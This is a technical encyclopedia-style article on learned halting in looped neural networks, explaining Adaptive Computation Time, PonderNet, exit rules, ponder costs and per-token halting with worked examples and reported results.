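# Learned halting in variable-depth neural networks

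## Networks that repeat a block, and the question of when to stop

A looped network, also called a recurrent-depth or weight-tied network, is a neural network that passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. Most current examples are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Each pass through the block is called an iteration. Because every iteration uses the same weights, the number of iterations can change after training, so the same network can run its block three times on one input and thirty times on another.

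Learned halting means training part of the network to decide when to stop repeating the block. A small extra layer, the halting head, reads the state after each iteration and outputs a score for stopping there. The aim is to save computation on easy inputs without losing accuracy on hard ones. Alex Graves proposed such a mechanism for recurrent networks, called Adaptive Computation Time, in 2016, and a probabilistic version called PonderNet followed in 2021. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) describe these as the two standard designs and say that recent looped language models use variants of both.

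### Embed, repeat, decode

A looped network first embeds its input: it turns each token (a word, part of a word, or a digit) into a vector. The shared block then updates all these vectors together, as often as the setting requires. A final component decodes the last state into a prediction. In the notation of equations, close to the form that Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, use in their survey of the field:

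$$h_0 = E(x), \qquad h_t = F(h_{t-1}) \ \text{ for } t = 1, \dots, T, \qquad \hat{y} = G(h_T).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $E$ the embedding, $F$ the shared block, $G$ the decoder and $T$ the number of iterations. The trajectory for that input is the sequence of states $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The cap is the largest $T$ the designer allows, and it may differ between training and test time.

In this version the input enters once, through $h_0$. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, build their networks this way. Anything about the input that iteration 20 needs must have survived nineteen rewrites of the state. Many designs therefore feed the input back in at every iteration, which the field calls input injection. The simplest form adds the original embedding to the current state, as Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers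 via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, do:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1} + h_0).$$

The difference matters most over long runs. If repeated application of $F$ pulls every state towards one fixed point, a network without injection approaches the same state for every input and eventually loses the information about $x$. Injection lets the fixed point depend on $x$, so the state can settle on an answer for that input.

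*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, describes a larger design with ordinary layers before and after the loop. The state starts as random noise, which encourages the network to reach the same final state from any starting point. Each iteration concatenates the embedded input with the state, and a learned matrix brings the result back to the state's normal width. The model has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after, so at 32 iterations it performs $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers' worth of computation with the weights of eight.

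### Why inputs differ: adding two numbers

*On the Number of Iterations Required by von Neumann Addition* (Grübel and Reimers, 2001) analyses a way to add two numbers that works on all columns at once, instead of one at a time as in the schoolbook method, and repeats one step until the addition is finished. This procedure is a good model of a looped network because only the number of repeats changes.

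For binary numbers the procedure keeps a running sum and a row of carries. Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues, in *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*, write the whole loop in three lines. The new sum is the column-by-column sum with carrying ignored, so that 1 and 1 give 0. The new row of carries has a 1 for every column that held two 1s, moved one place to the left. When no carries remain, the sum is the answer. This is 1111 + 0001, or 15 + 1:

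| Iteration | Sum | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| start | 01111 | 00001 |
| 1 | 01110 | 00010 |
| 2 | 01100 | 00100 |
| 3 | 01000 | 01000 |
| 4 | 00000 | 10000 |
| 5 | 10000 | 00000 |

Adding 0101 and 1010 takes one iteration. No column holds two 1s, so the first iteration gives 1111 with no carries, and the loop ends. The previous problem also has four digits, but it takes five iterations.

The longest chain of carries determines the number of iterations. A chain starts in a column with two 1s and continues through each following column that holds exactly one. Adding numbers of $n$ digits takes at most $n + 1$ iterations, but Grübel and Reimers report that the average on random inputs is only about $\log_2 n$. Two random thousand-digit numbers take around ten iterations, while the worst case takes 1,001. The length of the input therefore sets the maximum but is a poor guide to the typical number.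 A network that always ran the maximum number of iterations would be correct, but most of those iterations would be unnecessary on nearly every input.

Looped transformers can in principle carry out much the same step. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) shows that $n$-digit binary addition breaks down into $n + 1$ repeats of one operation that a transformer of fixed depth can express. Each training example comes with its step count, computed from the length of the problem, so the network does not have to discover how many repeats it needs.

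That is reasonable for addition, where the algorithm is already known. Kohli and colleagues object that in realistic settings one cannot infer a task's difficulty from a simple feature such as its length. Their example is the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". Completing it takes two facts in sequence, first that John Lennon performed the song and then whom he married. A much longer sentence might need only one. Even knowing the number of reasoning steps would not tell us how many iterations the network needs, because one iteration of a trained block need not perform one step of the human procedure. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) therefore distinguish the number of transitions the task requires from the number of times the network applies its block.

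An addition program can check the carries and stop when they are all zero. A trained network's state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, none of which reliably indicates that the computation is unfinished, so a halting head has to learn a substitute for that check.

### Early exits and written-out reasoning

Looped networks and ordinary transformers can both have early exits, which are points before the last layer or iteration at which a network may stop and answer. In a transformer with 24 different layers, a designer might attach a small classifier after every sixth layer so that the network can stop early on easy inputs. This saves computation, but the network has no 25th layer for an input that would benefit from one. A looped network can always apply its block again, although the result isn't guaranteed to be any good.

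A network can have weight sharing without early exit, or the reverse. Le and colleagues give the example of PABEE, an early-exit method that stops once predictions have stayed the same across several consecutive layers. It runs on BERT, whose layers each have their own weights, and on ALBERT, whose layers share weights. Only the ALBERT version counts as a looped network, and it would still count without the early exits.

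Language models that write out their reasoning do extra computation by producing a chain of intermediate tokens, each of which becomes part of the text the model reads when it produces the next. Every token still passes through the same number of layers, and the extra computation ends when the model begins its answer and then emits an end marker. A looped network does its extra computation within a single position, before any token appears. According to Geiping and colleagues, it therefore needs no training examples of written reasoning and no long context window to hold intermediate steps. However, it leaves no readable record. The two methods can be combined, since a looped language model can write out a chain of reasoning and run several iterations for each token in it. Methods that shorten the chain do not change the number of iterations per token, which is why Pagadala (2026), in *When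 Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, treats them as adjacent work.

### How many iterations to use in training

A looped network needs some number of iterations during training, whether or not it has a halting head. The designer can fix one number for every input, or match the number to the problem as Fan and colleagues do. The third common option is sampled-depth training, which draws the number at random. If $\ell(\theta; x, T)$ is the prediction loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ after $T$ iterations, sampled-depth training minimises the average

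$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \Lambda}\, \big[\, \ell(\theta; x, T)\, \big],$$

where $\Lambda$ is a distribution that the designer picks. Kohli and colleagues draw one number per training batch from a Poisson distribution, clipped to lie between two and eight by default. Geiping and colleagues draw one for each sequence, from a distribution with a heavy tail, so that the network occasionally runs far longer than usual. Since the network cannot rely on any particular stopping point, it comes under pressure to hold a usable answer at many of them.

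Sampled-depth training needs no halting head. After training, the user picks a number of iterations and runs every input for that long. This makes it the natural baseline for learned halting, and Wu and colleagues use it as one. They consider a halting head worthwhile only if it outperforms a network without one that runs every input for the same number of iterations.

### What the head outputs, what trains it, and what stops the network

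Learned halting involves three design choices that descriptions often conflate: what the halting head outputs, what loss trains it, and what exit rule converts its outputs into a stopping iteration after training. Changing any one of these alone can alter how much computation is saved.

In most current designs, the head outputs a conditional halting probability after each iteration, which is the probability of stopping now if the network has not already stopped. Together, these probabilities determine a stopping distribution over the iterations up to the cap. A head could instead estimate whether the current answer is correct, but that would require different training.

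The loss determines how to interpret the head's outputs. A mixture loss blends the states or outputs of all iterations, weighted by the stopping distribution, and scores the single resulting prediction. A per-step loss scores each iteration's prediction separately, then averages the losses with the same weights. Wu and colleagues use the same kind of head with both losses, so the form of its output reveals little about how it was trained. Kuo and colleagues instead sample one stopping iteration, compute the loss there, and use reinforcement learning to make the head more likely to choose iterations with low loss.

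Most of these losses also train the block. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that under a per-step loss the stopping distribution determines both when to stop at test time and how strongly each iteration is trained to predict. An iteration to which the head assigns almost no probability receives almost no training. If early stopping then gives poor results, the cause may be the head or the states available to it. Popescu and colleagues distinguish between these causes with forced exits, which evaluate the prediction at a chosen iteration regardless of the head's output.

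The exit rule comes last, and different rules can make the same trained head stop at different iterations. Suppose the cap is four and the head gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 for stopping at iterations one to four. The mean of this distribution, the expected halting steps, is 2.0. A rule that picks the most probable iteration stops after one. A rule that waits until the accumulated probability reaches 90 per cent runs all four, because the first three probabilities add up to only 0.8. A rule that draws the stopping point at random runs two on average. All three rules are in use. Wu and colleagues call the threshold on accumulated probability standard, PonderNet draws at random, and Kuo and colleagues draw at random in training but take the most probable iteration at test time. The number of iterations the network actually runs, its realised steps, therefore can't be interpreted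 without knowing the exit rule.

A halting rule saves computation only if the software stops iterating when the rule is met. Ouro, a publicly released family of looped language models, has a trained halting head and a threshold rule. Pagadala examined the released code and found that it computes all the iterations before selecting which one to read the answer from.

### More iterations and harder problems

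A looped network can go beyond its training in two ways. Iteration extrapolation means running more iterations at test time than in training. Problem extrapolation means solving inputs that are longer or harder than those in training. Published papers use similar terms for both. Kohli and colleagues use "depth extrapolation" for questions with more reasoning steps, which is problem extrapolation, while Le and colleagues use "recurrence-depth extrapolation" for iterations. Le and colleagues also warn that improvement with more iterations does not by itself demonstrate extrapolation, since training may have covered those depths. If training samples the number of iterations from a heavy-tailed distribution, there may be no sharp line between depths that training covered and depths beyond it.

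Problem extrapolation usually requires iteration extrapolation because one pass through the block can do only a limited amount of computation. In the addition procedure, for example, a carry moves one column per iteration. If a network learned this procedure on numbers of up to 20 digits, with one more iteration than the number of digits, it ran at most 21 iterations in training, but a 60-digit sum can need 61.

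Harder problems don't always need more iterations than the network used in training. Training may have used more iterations than its problems needed, and the extra ones can be enough for somewhat harder problems; the average random 60-digit sum takes only about six iterations. A block might also learn a faster method than the obvious one. And some long problems can be reduced to shorter ones. In one task that Liang and colleagues study, each step multiplies the running value by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by $M$. If one of the multipliers is a multiple of $M$, the result of that step is 1 whatever came before, so a network could ignore everything earlier in the chain.

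A network that shares its weights across iterations can run a 61st iteration even if it was trained with far fewer. Some designs also give each iteration parameters of its own, and these need a rule for which parameters to use in the extra iterations. The state may not stay useful for that long, and extra iterations can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which the literature calls overthinking. A learned halting head must also score states from iterations that were never reached in training. For example, a head trained on sums of up to 20 digits could fit its data perfectly by always stopping at the 21st iteration, but it would then stop too early on any 60-digit sum whose carries need more iterations.

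## How a halting score becomes a stopping step

After iteration $t$, the simplest halting head multiplies the state $h_t$ by a learned vector $w$, adds a learned constant $b$, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic sigmoid $\sigma$ turns large positive numbers into scores near 1 and large negative numbers into scores near 0. If the state has 2,048 numbers, the head has only 2,049 parameters, so it adds very little computation compared with the block. Some heads instead output two values, one for halting and one for continuing, and the network stops when the halting value is larger.

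A halting score has two standard meanings. Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) treats it as a share of the final answer, so a score of 0.5 after the second iteration means that half of the answer comes from that iteration. PonderNet treats it as the chance that a network stops at an iteration it has reached, so a network that reaches the second iteration would stop there half the time. The same scores therefore give different stopping distributions in the two methods.

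### Shares and chances

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adds up the scores until the total reaches $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. The network stops at that iteration, $N$, which receives whatever the earlier scores have left over:

$$N = \min\Big\{ n : \sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t \ge 1 - \varepsilon \Big\}, \qquad p_t = s_t \ \text{ for } t < N, \qquad p_N = 1 - \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} s_t.$$

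Suppose the head outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops after three iterations with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The third weight is what remains of 1 after the first two scores, so any third score of 0.19 or more would have given the same weights. Without the constant $\varepsilon$, even the easiest input would need two iterations, because a sigmoid never quite reaches 1. ACT uses the weights to average the states and outputs of the iterations it has run, so the halting scores determine both how long the network runs and how much each iteration contributes.

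Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treat the score as a conditional halting probability. To find the probability of stopping at exactly iteration $t$, they multiply the score by the chance that the network has survived all the earlier iterations:

$$p_t = s_t \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} (1 - s_j).$$

The network again stops at the first iteration with probability 0.3. It reaches the second with probability 0.7, so it stops there with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. It reaches the third with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. If the cap is three iterations, it must stop there, so the probability of stopping at the third is also 0.35.

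| Iteration | Score | ACT weight | Chance of reaching it (PonderNet) | PonderNet probability, cap of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two readings differ more when scores are low. If the head outputs 0.2 at every iteration, ACT's total reaches 0.99 after five iterations. Under PonderNet's reading, the probability of having stopped reaches 0.99 only after 21, because each iteration adds just a fifth of the remaining probability.

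Once the shares in ACT add up to 1, there is nothing left to assign to a further iteration, whereas the chances in PonderNet always leave some probability for another. Banino and colleagues point out that PonderNet can therefore compute as many iterations as the designer likes during training, regardless of where the head would have stopped, while in ACT the scores also determine how far training runs. Later work has mostly followed PonderNet. *Sparse Universal Transformer* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same product and describes it as breaking a stick, where each iteration snaps off a fraction $s_t$ of the piece still left. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the exit gate of Ouro.

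### Leftover probability at the cap

PonderNet's probabilities add up to 1 only if the number of iterations has no limit. With the scores above and a cap of three, the formula gives 0.3, 0.35 and 0.14, which leaves 0.21 unassigned. Banino and colleagues suggest either dividing each probability by their total, 0.79, which gives about 0.38, 0.44 and 0.18, or adding the unassigned 0.21 to the last iteration's probability, as in the table.

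The second remedy, giving the leftover probability to the last iteration, lets the network compute each earlier stopping probability from scores it has already produced. Dividing by the total instead requires the scores of every iteration up to the cap, so the network cannot compute the probabilities as it runs. Ouro uses the second remedy. Assigning the leftover this way also makes the head's last score irrelevant, which is why *CHASE* (2026), a design that adds exit gates to a looped version of the Mamba language-model architecture, has no gate at the final iteration.

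Tan and colleagues blend the states of several iterations inside the network, so they need weights that add up to 1 after every iteration, not just at the cap. After each iteration, they put all the unused probability on the current state, as if the cap had been reached. With the same scores, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 after two iterations, then 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35 after three.

The leftover probability can be large even when no single score is unusual. If a head outputs 0.1 at every iteration and the cap is eight, iteration eight gets $0.9^7$, or 48 per cent, of the probability. If the designer raises the cap to 16, iteration eight gets only 5 per cent and iteration 16 gets 21 per cent. A large probability at the cap is therefore evidence that earlier scores were low, not that the last iteration is a particularly good place to stop.

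### One decision per token or per sequence

A transformer holds a separate state for each token, so the head can halt each token separately or the whole sequence at once. *Universal Transformers* (2018) applies ACT token by token, with a separate running total for each. When a token's total crosses the threshold, its state stays fixed while the others continue to update. The loop ends when all tokens have halted or the network reaches its maximum number of steps.

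*Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) raises three objections to halting each position separately. First, a halted position can never change again, but some positions only need to pause and be updated later. In $4 \times (5 + 6) - 7$, the network has no need to update the positions of the 4 and the 7 until it has computed $5 + 6$, but then it does. Second, a long sequence requires many halting decisions, and any of them may come too early. Third, halting a few positions saves nothing if the network has to keep running until the last one halts.

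The proposed alternative averages the states of all positions and feeds the average to one head, which makes a single halting decision for the whole sequence. A separate gate lets individual positions pause and resume. On a task of evaluating nested list operations, this design scored 83.2 per cent on test inputs similar to the training data, while a version with per-token halting scored 58.9 per cent. On longer inputs of 500 to 600 tokens, both versions scored about 11 per cent.

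Results on translation favour the opposite choice, a separate depth for each token. Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, compared per-token depth with one depth for the whole sentence in a decoder with six different blocks, an early-exit network rather than a looped one. In English-to-French translation, a per-token head matched the quality of a standard six-block model while using an average of 2.4 blocks. Choosing one depth for the whole sentence improved only marginally on models of fixed depth. The per-token models ran the fewest blocks near the end of a sentence, where only a full stop and an end marker remained.

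These results are compatible because stopping too early affects the tasks differently. A nested list has one answer that depends on every position, so one position that halts too soon can make the answer wrong. A translation consists of many predictions, some much easier than others. A designer can also use a per-token head to make a single halting decision. For example, Pagadala reads Ouro's gate only at the last token of a multiple-choice question and applies the result to the whole question.

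### What the head reads, and whether iterations share it

ACT, PonderNet and Ouro all use a single linear layer as the head. In *PALBERT*, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) suspected that this was too simple and used a three-layer network instead. They also gave the head the previous state, because one state does not show whether the computation is still changing. They worked with ALBERT, which runs its shared layer twelve times.

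Their evidence for the larger head is weak. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the simple head scored 56.5, compared with 56.3 with three layers, 56.9 with the extra state, and 57.4 with both. The scores of that last version had a standard deviation of 1.7 across five training runs. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* reports a bigger gain from giving the head two successive states, with accuracy on the list task rising from 77.7 to 83.2 per cent. However, that head takes the current state and the next one as input, so the network has to run an extra iteration before the head can compute whether to stop at the current one.

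All these heads use the same weights at every iteration, as the block does. *AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each iteration its own two-layer gate. The gate's output multiplies the iteration's update to a token, so it works in the opposite direction from a halting score. When the output falls below 0.0001, the update would be almost nothing, so the token stops, and a mask keeps it stopped for all later iterations. The gate outputs don't form a stopping distribution, so they don't have to add up to 1.

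Song and colleagues adopted separate gates because a single shared gate failed in their 70-million-parameter model. Training often ended with almost no tokens halting, or with all of them halting at the first step. Sharing is probably not the only cause. Ouro uses one gate for every iteration, and Zhu and colleagues add a loss term to keep its distribution from collapsing onto a single step. AdaPonderLM also needs an added term, which penalizes the smallest tenth of its gate values. Song and colleagues report that collapse became worse when they penalized all the values instead.

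That penalty also strongly influences how many tokens stop, so the gates mainly choose which tokens stop and when. Song and colleagues tested the timing by comparing the learned gates with two fixed schedules that let a set proportion of tokens continue at each iteration. The learned gates gave the lowest loss for the same amount of computation. The fixed schedules also dropped the tokens with the smallest gate values, so the comparison supports the learned timing more than the learned choice of tokens.

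Like any parameters specific to one iteration, separate gates also don't cover iterations beyond those used in training, so a model trained with four gates has none for a fifth iteration.

### Deciding along the way or in advance

A halting head can run after every iteration and use everything the network has computed so far, or it can read the input once and set a computation budget. Elbayad and colleagues tried both for individual tokens. One head read the state after the first block and picked one of the six exits, while the other decided after each block whether to stop. In German-to-English translation, deciding after each block gave better quality for the same computation. One such model roughly matched a standard six-block model while using an average of 1.4 blocks per token.

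Some researchers still favor budgets, partly because a halting head has no direct examples of correct stopping points to learn from. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Depth-Adaptive Transformers*, argue that this makes the head inaccurate and unstable. They drop it and estimate each word's difficulty beforehand, for example from how informative the word is about the correct label, and report speeding up text classification by up to seven times. Le and colleagues describe a looped design, Mixture-of-Recursions, that can either assign each token its number of iterations at the start or select the highest-scoring tokens for further work at each step. Selection is difficult when the model generates text, because a token would have to be ranked against later tokens that do not exist yet. The router, the part of the network that selects tokens, then has to predict from the text so far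 whether the token would have been selected.

A budget works better when difficulty can be predicted at the start. In text classification, a common word such as "the" is easy in nearly every sentence. In the addition procedure, however, a head that sets the budget would have to find the longest chain of carries before the network had performed any of them.

### Exit rules

At each iteration, PonderNet randomly stops with probability $s_t$ and otherwise continues. Over many inputs, the average number of iterations matches the mean of the distribution, but an individual input can stop too early or too late. Balagansky and Gavrilov note that a first score of 0.1 makes one input in ten stop after a single layer.

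Q-exit (the Q stands for "quantile") replaces the random draw with a threshold. The network adds up the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and stops when the total reaches a chosen value $q$. With the simple head and $q = 0.5$, Q-exit scored 55.7 on CoLA, against 50.8 for random draws. Averaging the predictions of all twelve passes scored 55.9, so the threshold recovered nearly all of the loss from random draws. Ouro uses the same rule.

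The threshold can be changed after training without changing the weights. Tan and colleagues train with a threshold of 0.999 and report that adjusting it afterwards saves steps while maintaining performance. Balagansky and Gavrilov, however, found that thresholds above 0.5 reduced accuracy and often made the network run all twelve passes.

Another rule takes the most probable iteration. Balagansky and Gavrilov rejected it because the network would have to run every layer to identify that iteration. This is slightly too strong, since the network can stop as soon as the probability still unassigned is no larger than the largest value so far. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it must run three iterations before it can be certain that the first was the most probable and use its answer.

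Elbayad and colleagues stop computation when a single score exceeds 0.5, without using the distribution. This rule ignores earlier scores, so a head that outputs 0.2 every time never triggers it, while a 90 per cent threshold on accumulated probability would stop after eleven iterations.

With a higher cap, the rules can disagree more widely than in the earlier four-iteration example. Suppose that the cap is eight and the stopping probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0, 0, 0 and 0.15:

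| Exit rule | Iterations run |
|---|---|
| Accumulated probability of 50 per cent | 1 |
| Accumulated probability of 80 per cent | 3 |
| Accumulated probability of 90 per cent | 8 |
| Random draw | 2.6 on average |
| Most probable iteration | 1 |
| Single score above 0.5 | 8 |

### A threshold stops at a percentile

The expected halting steps in this example are

$$1(0.5) + 2(0.2) + 3(0.1) + 4(0.05) + 8(0.15) = 2.6.$$

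Under the 90 per cent threshold, the network nevertheless runs all eight iterations, because the accumulated probability is 0.85 after four iterations and stays there until the eighth takes it past 0.9. The rule stops at the 90th percentile of the distribution, which can be far from the mean. A network with halting probabilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.6 for its first three iterations also has a mean halting step of 2.6, but it stops after three under the same threshold. As Wu and colleagues point out, the expected halting steps therefore do not measure how much computation a network with a threshold rule performs.

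With a threshold of $1 - \varepsilon$ and a cap of $T$, the network runs all $T$ iterations whenever the last one holds more than $\varepsilon$ of the probability. The rest can all be at iteration one, so the mean can be as low as about $1 + \varepsilon(T - 1)$, which is 1.7 for a 90 per cent threshold and a cap of eight. With those settings, a head that gives the same score every time must output at least 0.28 to avoid the cap. Even mildly low scores can make the network run to the cap, because the last iteration also collects the leftover probability. At a low threshold, the network can instead stop before the mean. In the table, the 50 per cent rule stops after one iteration although the mean is 2.6.

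Graves found the same gap between mean and actual steps in 2016, and it is one reason why ACT treats scores as shares. In a footnote, he considers the product formula that PonderNet later adopted, with a penalty on the mean number of steps. Networks trained this way learned to set the first score just below the stopping threshold, keep the following scores at zero, and then stop much later with one high score. With scores of 0.98, eight zeros and then 1, the mean is only 1.18 steps, but the network runs ten. The tenth iteration has a weight of only 2 per cent in the averaged output, so the networks learned to increase its effect by making its vectors much larger than the first iteration's. ACT's penalty, the ponder cost, is based on the number of iterations the network actually runs.

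## Training on a weighted average of outputs: Adaptive Computation Time

Graves designed Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and normally update their state once per element. With ACT, the network can update its state several times, using the same weights each time, before it reads the next element. A binary flag added to the input marks the first update, so the network can distinguish a new element from another update on the same one.

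The halting head is difficult to train because the stopping iteration is a whole number. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how a slight change in it would change the loss. If the output came only from the network's last state, raising a score from 0.40 to 0.41 would usually leave both the stopping iteration and the loss unchanged, so the head would learn nothing. Graves mentions an earlier design with this limitation, Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-delimiting networks of 2012, in which a halting neuron stops the computation at a simple threshold and no gradient reaches the halting time.

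### Averaging makes the score trainable

ACT instead answers from all the iterations it has run. Let $h_t$ be the state after iteration $t$, $y_t$ the output computed from it, and $p_t$ the weight that the accumulated scores give it. The network uses

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t h_t, \qquad \bar{y} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t y_t.$$

The averaged output $\bar{y}$ is the prediction, and the network carries the averaged state $\bar{h}$ forward to the next element. A small change in a score now shifts a little weight from one iteration to another, so the loss changes smoothly. Graves considered drawing the stopping iteration at random instead, but expected the noise to accumulate over a long sequence of halting decisions, each of which affects the later ones.

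With nothing to hold it back, such a network would tend to run as long as possible. ACT therefore adds a ponder cost to the loss. For one element, the cost is $N + R$, where $N$ is the number of iterations run and $R$ is the remainder, the weight left for the last of them. The training loss is

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau \sum (N + R),$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, the sum runs over the elements of the sequence, and the time penalty $\tau$ sets the price of computation. $N$ is what the designer wants to reduce, but only $R$ has a useful gradient. Training treats $N$ as a constant and reduces $R$, which it can do only by raising the earlier scores.

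For any iteration before the last, the gradient of the whole loss with respect to its score is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar{y}} \cdot (y_t - y_N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar{h}} \cdot (h_t - h_N) - \tau \qquad (t < N).$$

Raising $s_t$ moves weight from the last iteration to iteration $t$. The first two terms measure whether this shift would hurt the prediction, and the third is a constant pull towards stopping earlier. The score of the last iteration gets no gradient, because its weight is what remains after the other weights are assigned.

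Suppose the correct output is 1, the first iteration gives 0.6, the second and last gives 0.9, and the loss is the squared error. With a first score of 0.3, the average is 0.81. Raising the score lowers the ponder cost but moves the average further from 1, and near 0.3 the prediction loss rises by about 0.11 per unit of score. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the prediction loss has the larger effect and training lowers the score. If $\tau$ is 0.2, training raises the score, but only to about 0.78, where the two effects balance. The threshold is 0.99, so the network still runs both iterations, although the second has a weight of only 22 per cent in the average.

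Averaging also assumes that a blend of two states represents something between them. Graves gives several reasons to expect this, including that neural representations often behave roughly linearly and that training should in any case put nearly all the weight on one iteration. The second expectation matters more for saving computation, but a later test on image networks contradicted it.

Two further settings limit the number of iterations early in training. The constant $b$ in the halting head starts at a positive value, 1 in the experiments, so that the first scores are near 0.73 and the network stops after about two iterations. The number of iterations also has a cap, $M$, which was 100 in most experiments. Graves lowered it to 20 for addition because some networks ran for very many iterations early in training. After training, the networks stopped far short of the cap.

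### The jump in the ponder cost

Treating $N$ as a constant ignores the point at which it changes. Suppose the second score is 0.5, a third iteration is available, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the network stops once the scores add up to at least 0.99.

| First score | Total after two | Iterations run, $N$ | Remainder, $R$ | Ponder cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.489 | 0.989 | 3 | 0.011 | 3.011 |
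| 0.490 | 0.990 | 2 | 0.510 | 2.510 |

Raising the first score by 0.001 lowers the cost by 0.501, whereas the gradient implies a drop of only 0.001. The network's prediction hardly changes, because the third iteration had only about 1 per cent of the weight. In general, the drop in cost is 1 minus the score of the new last iteration, so it is largest when that score is low.

The gradient has the right sign, since higher scores never increase the cost, but it doesn't reflect how close the network is to saving an iteration. First scores of 0.1 and 0.489 get the same gradient, although a tiny increase would save a third of the computation in the second case and nothing in the first. The cost is also a poor measure of computation when the network runs few iterations. A network that runs one iteration has a remainder of 1 and a cost of 2, while the cost of running two iterations can be as low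 as 2.01.

Graves described the cost as smooth in an early version of his paper, and in the published acknowledgements he thanks five readers for pointing out the jumps. It is unclear how much harm the jumps do. In *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016) ignored them, as Graves had, and found that this did not impede training. Later users report unstable training, but they changed several things at once or blamed several causes, and none isolated the effect of the jumps.

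### What Graves tested in 2016

Graves's experiments showed that a network could learn by gradient descent how many iterations to run. They used small recurrent networks and are now mainly of historical interest. For each task, Graves trained 20 networks at each of many values of $\tau$ and compared them with a standard network. Most of the networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with gated memory.

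The parity task presented a single vector of 64 elements, with between 1 and 64 of them set to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0. The network had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd. A standard recurrent network, which updates only once on a single vector, had an error rate of almost 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the mean error was below 5 per cent. In the more successful networks, the number of iterations grew roughly in line with the number of nonzero elements.

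In the logic task, each input vector listed up to ten logic gates to apply in turn, and the result carried over to the next vector. The sequence error, which counts a sequence as wrong if any output in it is wrong, fell from about 20 per cent to almost zero when the penalty was 0.01 or less. But the networks did not always allocate iterations sensibly, and some used more than ten to evaluate a single gate.

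In the addition task, networks had to output running totals of up to five numbers with up to five digits each. Networks with ACT solved it at every penalty tried, and the most efficient ones used about one more iteration for each extra digit, as in ordinary long addition. Sorting between 2 and 15 numbers was harder. ACT cut the error from about 12 to about 6 per cent, but the best networks with ACT used roughly nine times as much computation as those without it.

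The fifth task was predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, where ACT made little difference to the error. The networks used more steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops, but not at random ID numbers, where extra computation could not have improved the prediction. The number of steps therefore did not simply follow the network's uncertainty, which was high over the ID numbers but tends not to rise at a comma or full stop, since a space always follows.

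The penalty $\tau$ needed tuning for each task. In the logic task, a high $\tau$ reduced the network to one iteration, where it behaved exactly like a network without ACT. In the parity task, a low $\tau$ gave accurate networks, but their running times varied widely between training runs. In the addition task, unusually, higher penalties led to faster learning. Graves called this sensitivity to $\tau$ a weakness and suggested that $\tau$ could be set in a principled way only where error and computation can be measured in a common unit, such as money.

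### More computation or better-placed computation

In the four synthetic tasks, ACT let the network make more updates per element than the standard network and determine how many to make. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated the effects of these two changes using a network that repeats every element a fixed number of times and returns its last state, with no halting head or averaging. They counted a task as solved at 98 per cent accuracy.

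| Task and network | Solved | Training steps | Average repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, ACT, $\tau = 0.01$ | Yes | 53,000 | 1.81 |
| Parity, ACT, $\tau = 0.001$ | Yes | 55,000 | 2.04 |
| Parity, two fixed repeats | Yes | 22,000 | 2 |
| Addition, ACT, $\tau = 0.01$ | Yes | 899,000 | 5.08 |
| Addition, ACT, $\tau = 0.001$ | No | – | 11.91 |
| Addition, two fixed repeats | No | – | 2 |
| Addition, three fixed repeats | Yes | 997,000 | 3 |
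| Addition, five fixed repeats | Yes | 514,000 | 5 |

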